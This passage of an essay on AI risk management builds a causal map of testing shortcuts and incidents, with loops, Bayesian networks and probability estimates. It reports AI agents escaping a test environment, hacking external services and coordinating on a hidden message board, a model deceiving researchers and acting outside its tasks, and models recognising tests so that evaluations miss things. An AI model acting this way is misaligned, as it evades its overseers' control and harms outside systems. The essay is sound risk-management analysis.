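4. The company delegates more of the testing to its own models.
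5. The model recognises tests.
6. A harmful tendency goes undetected.
7. A serious incident follows.
8. The company tightens its release requirements.

The table lists the ten arrows. The last carries a minus sign, because tighter requirements may keep the company from bringing a release forward.

| Arrow | Evidence from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Press reports about OpenAI |
| 2 → 1 | Conjecture |
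| 2 → 3 | Press reports based on testers' accounts |
| 2 → 4 | Conjecture |
| 3 → 6 | Conjecture |
| 4 → 6 | Conjecture |
| 5 → 6 | Indirect |
| 6 → 7 | Incidents during testing |
| 7 → 8 | One incident, with a second possible cause |
| 8 → 2 (minus) | A pause in training and a cancelled release |

### The evidence for the arrows

The evidence that competition shortens testing comes mostly from testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving them only days to examine a new model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts this with the six months they had for GPT-4 in 2023. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people spoke up, and attributes the shorter tests to competition from firms such as DeepSeek in China. Both articles retell similar claims, so they shouldn't count as independent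 findings. But in July 2026 some testers made a similar complaint to Axios, whose *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they had days instead of the weeks they used to have.

The return arrow, from 2 to 1, is more doubtful. An early release gives the rival a reason to hurry, but the rival also needs a stronger model to release. The arrow from 3 to 6 is also conjecture, but a plausible one, since testers with less time will usually find less. The arrow from 5 to 6 has some indirect support. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that more capable systems might undermine the accuracy of the tests companies run on them. Their warning is general, and they don't say how often a model hides something because it has recognised a test.

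The arrow from 6 to 7 has the most dramatic evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Anthropic then checked its records and said its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These incidents happened during testing, so tighter rules on release would not have prevented them. A group drawing this map today would probably add an event for a model escaping its test environment.

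OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards, mainly those for training and testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The arrow from 7 to 8 is therefore plausible, but the incident may have mattered less than its timing suggests.

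Two events support the arrow from 8 to 2. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. In late September, it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. This shows that requirements can stop a release, but not that the recent tightening caused the cancellation, because the model might have failed the old requirements as well.

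### Central events and loops

Event 2, the early release, has the most links, with two arrows in and three out. Event 6, the undetected tendency, has four links, and no other event has more than two. A group deciding where to intervene would probably start with these two events.

The map has three feedback loops. Events 1 and 2 form a reinforcing loop, the race between the two companies. The other two loops run from 2 through either 3 or 4 to 6, and then through 7 and 8 back to 2. Each contains one minus sign, so both are balancing loops and should eventually slow the company down. But both pass through event 7, so they act only after a serious incident, which may be too late for a company worried about catastrophes.

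Suppose the group adds a ninth event, "tests before release reveal a harmful tendency", with an arrow to event 8. In the map, the company can now tighten its requirements before an incident. OpenAI's conduct in August supports this arrow. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra after internal tests, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added a monitoring requirement for Astra after concluding that the model might be dangerous. But the incident had happened only weeks earlier and may have made OpenAI more cautious than usual.

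The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits a slightly different arrow, which runs directly from the test findings to event 2 with a minus sign. A company can leave its requirements unchanged and still refuse to release a model that fails them.

Event 9 also needs incoming arrows. Shorter tests reveal less, so event 3 should have a minus arrow to event 9. This completes a loop from 2 to 3 to 9 to 8 and back to 2, which is reinforcing because it has two minus signs. A company that hurries will test less, find less, and have less reason to slow down. The early warning is therefore weakest when the company is in the greatest hurry. One remedy is a minimum testing time that managers cannot shorten.

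The map may need an arrow from event 8 to event 4. OpenAI expanded its use of models to monitor other models while it was tightening its safeguards, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Adding the arrow creates another loop, from 8 to 4 to 6 to 7 and back to 8. If delegation causes testers to miss more, the loop is reinforcing, so each incident leads to more delegation and more missed problems. If automated monitors catch more than people do, the arrow from 4 to 6 should have a minus sign and the loop is balancing. Redrawing the map won't settle this, so the group would have to run experiments.

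### What arrows cannot show

Three arrows lead into event 6, but they don't show whether one cause is enough or several are needed together. The following example uses invented probabilities and ignores event 4 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Conditions that hold | Chance that a harmful tendency goes undetected |
|---|---|
| Neither event 3 nor event 5 | 0.05 |
| One of them | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.6 |

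The jump in the last row is plausible. Testers with plenty of time may be able to disguise their tests, and even a short test may expose a model that can't tell it is being tested. If the model recognises tests and the testers are also short of time, neither safeguard works.

Suppose each condition holds half the time. The overall chance still depends on how often they hold together:

- If they are independent: 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.2125
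- If they always coincide: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.325
- If they never coincide, so that exactly one always holds: 0.1

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although the arrows are identical. The conditions might well coincide in practice, because a very capable model is more likely to recognise tests and is also the one a company most wants to release quickly. The map has no event for the model's capability, so it doesn't show this connection.

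How much a safeguard reduces the chance depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. If the company guaranteed full testing time, the chance would fall to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.075. That is a reduction of 0.1375 if the conditions were independent and 0.25, nearly twice as much, if they always coincided. Preventing the model from recognising tests would reduce the chance by the same amount in each case, even though event 5 has only one link, the fewest on the map.

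*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake with phishing, in which attackers send messages to trick people into giving up passwords. An analyst who treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, because attackers learn from failed attempts. The paper suggests Bayesian networks for risks with known causal links, and copulas where the analyst doesn't want to assume a cause. Copulas are functions that describe how risks vary together, separately from how likely each one is.

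### Unrolling a loop

To put the whole map into a Bayesian network, the analyst has to unroll its loops into time periods, in three steps:

1. Choose a period, such as a quarter of a year.
2. Draw a separate copy of all eight events for each quarter.
3. Make at least one arrow in every loop run from one quarter to the next.

Only two arrows in the original map need to cross from one quarter to the next. An early release in one quarter may prompt the rival to release a stronger model in the next (2 → 1), and requirements that the company tightens in one quarter may hold back its release in the next (8 → 2). The other eight arrows can stay within a quarter. Since no arrow points back in time, no chain of arrows can return to its start.

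The number of probabilities experts must estimate for an event doubles with each yes-or-no cause it has. In the first quarter, events 1 and 5 have no causes and need one estimate each, event 6 needs eight, and the other five events need two each, for a total of 20. In later quarters, event 1 has one cause and event 2 has two, which raises the total to 23. If every later quarter uses the same probabilities, experts must supply 43 estimates. If they think conditions will change each quarter, a single year needs 20 + 3 × 23 = 89.

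Even that version doesn't show that some events tend to persist from one quarter to the next. Requirements usually stay in force after a company tightens them, and if one model recognises tests, its successor probably will too. Arrows from events 5 and 8 to their own copies in the next quarter would capture this but require three more estimates per quarter. A quarterly diagram is also too coarse to show a two-week pause like OpenAI's, but a weekly one would need 52 copies of the map to cover a year.

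Probabilities let the analyst work out how strong a loop is. In the race between events 1 and 2, leaving out event 8, suppose the rival has a 0.3 chance of releasing a stronger model in any quarter, or 0.6 if the company rushed a release in the previous one. The company rushes with a chance of 0.7 if the rival has just released a stronger model, and 0.2 otherwise. Its chance of rushing is 0.35 in the first quarter and 0.40 in the second, and it settles at about 0.41. If the 0.6 and the 0.7 are both raised to 0.9, the chance starts at 0.41 and climbs to about 0.71. Both versions contain the same reinforcing loop, but it adds only about 0.06 to the chance of rushing in the first, compared with about 0.30 in the second.

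The analyst turns the network into an influence diagram by making event 2 a decision, which then needs no probabilities. But the company has to put a value on every outcome, using one measure for both the revenue from an early release and the harm from an incident. The rule against forgetting also makes the diagram harder to solve. By the fourth quarter, the company would know about four quarters of rival releases, three of its own earlier decisions and three quarters of changes to its requirements. These ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 histories, and a complete plan needs a choice for each one. A computer can work through them, but managers would struggle to check the result.

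### Joining scenarios to estimates

Barrett and Baum (2017) made an early attempt to draw AI risks this way. They combined fault trees with an influence diagram to map the main paths to a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Touzet and colleagues report that Barrett and Baum did not quantify the risks, but saw the model as a foundation for doing so later. Their diagram could therefore show how events might combine but couldn't rank the options for preventing them.

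Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each, and they argue that analysts should now do both together. They call the scenario building "causal mapping", by which they mean any tracing of steps from a source of danger to a harm, with or without a workshop. In their view, analysts need estimates to weigh real trade-offs, and they need scenarios to avoid missing paths to harm. They criticise the common practice of treating a model's capability score as a measure of risk. A score for hacking skill, for instance, does not account for who would use the model or how well their targets defend themselves.

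Two methods could supply the missing probabilities. In work led by Murray, cybersecurity experts look at the hardest tasks a model can solve, then estimate the chance that attackers with such a model would complete one step of an attack. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. With invented values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, the result is 0.004. They recommend broad bands over exact figures because there is so little historical data. The formula covers a single path with no loops, so a company would need many calculations to cover even the eight-event map.

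Touzet and colleagues also warn against relying on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and proposes requiring safety documents before a major training run continues. But people writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support a conclusion, so they have less reason to search for every way the system could fail. A causal map would be a useful check because participants start by listing what could go wrong.

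The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls on signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories may express their estimates as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score, and a word such as "moderate" is acceptable, so probabilities are optional. A company could therefore use a causal map for the modelling, but it would still need to judge separately how likely and how severe the harm is.

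In a review from Oxford, Ziosi and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on how to capture the links between risks when there is little data. Nor have they agreed on how to combine test results, incident reports and records of how people use a model, or how to present an estimate without hiding how many paths could lead to harm. Papadatos and Murray worked on both this review and the paper by Touzet and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent, but the review is noticeably more cautious about numbers.

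### The case against numbers

The main worry is false precision. Ziosi and colleagues point out that because scores are easy to compare and add up, people are tempted to do so even when the scores are highly uncertain. This is most dangerous when managers use scores to compare very different risks or to divide a budget. Touzet and colleagues accept that people give numbers too much weight, and that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than qualitative ones. They propose showing the uncertainty. At the highest level of a scale they borrow from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, analysts present a family of risk curves so that readers can see how far the experts disagree.

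The earlier example suggests that this can work for some decisions. Suppose experts can say only that the 0.6 lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The overall chance could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.475, depending on how often the two conditions coincide. That range is nearly useless as a forecast. But guaranteeing full testing time lowers the overall chance to 0.075 in every case, so the company doesn't need the exact figure to see that the guarantee helps. It could not use the same range to decide whether the guarantee justifies a three-month delay.

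Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the more radical objection that better risk models cannot fix regulation that treats risk as a fixed property of a system, because companies adapt to the rules and the harm moves elsewhere. For example, a company might respond to tighter release requirements by calling its next model a minor update that doesn't need to meet them. The eight-event map has no arrow for this response, and better probabilities on its ten existing arrows would not reveal it. Paz is right about this, but his white paper doesn't test his alternative, which includes mapping feedback loops and simulating policies. Simulations also require numbers, so his argument is a better reason to keep revising the map than to avoid estimates.

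Some decisions don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines each combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events deemed unacceptable. An AI company could similarly refuse to release any model that deceives its testers, however small the estimated chance of harm. This rule depends on the tests detecting deception, and a model that recognises them might still pass.
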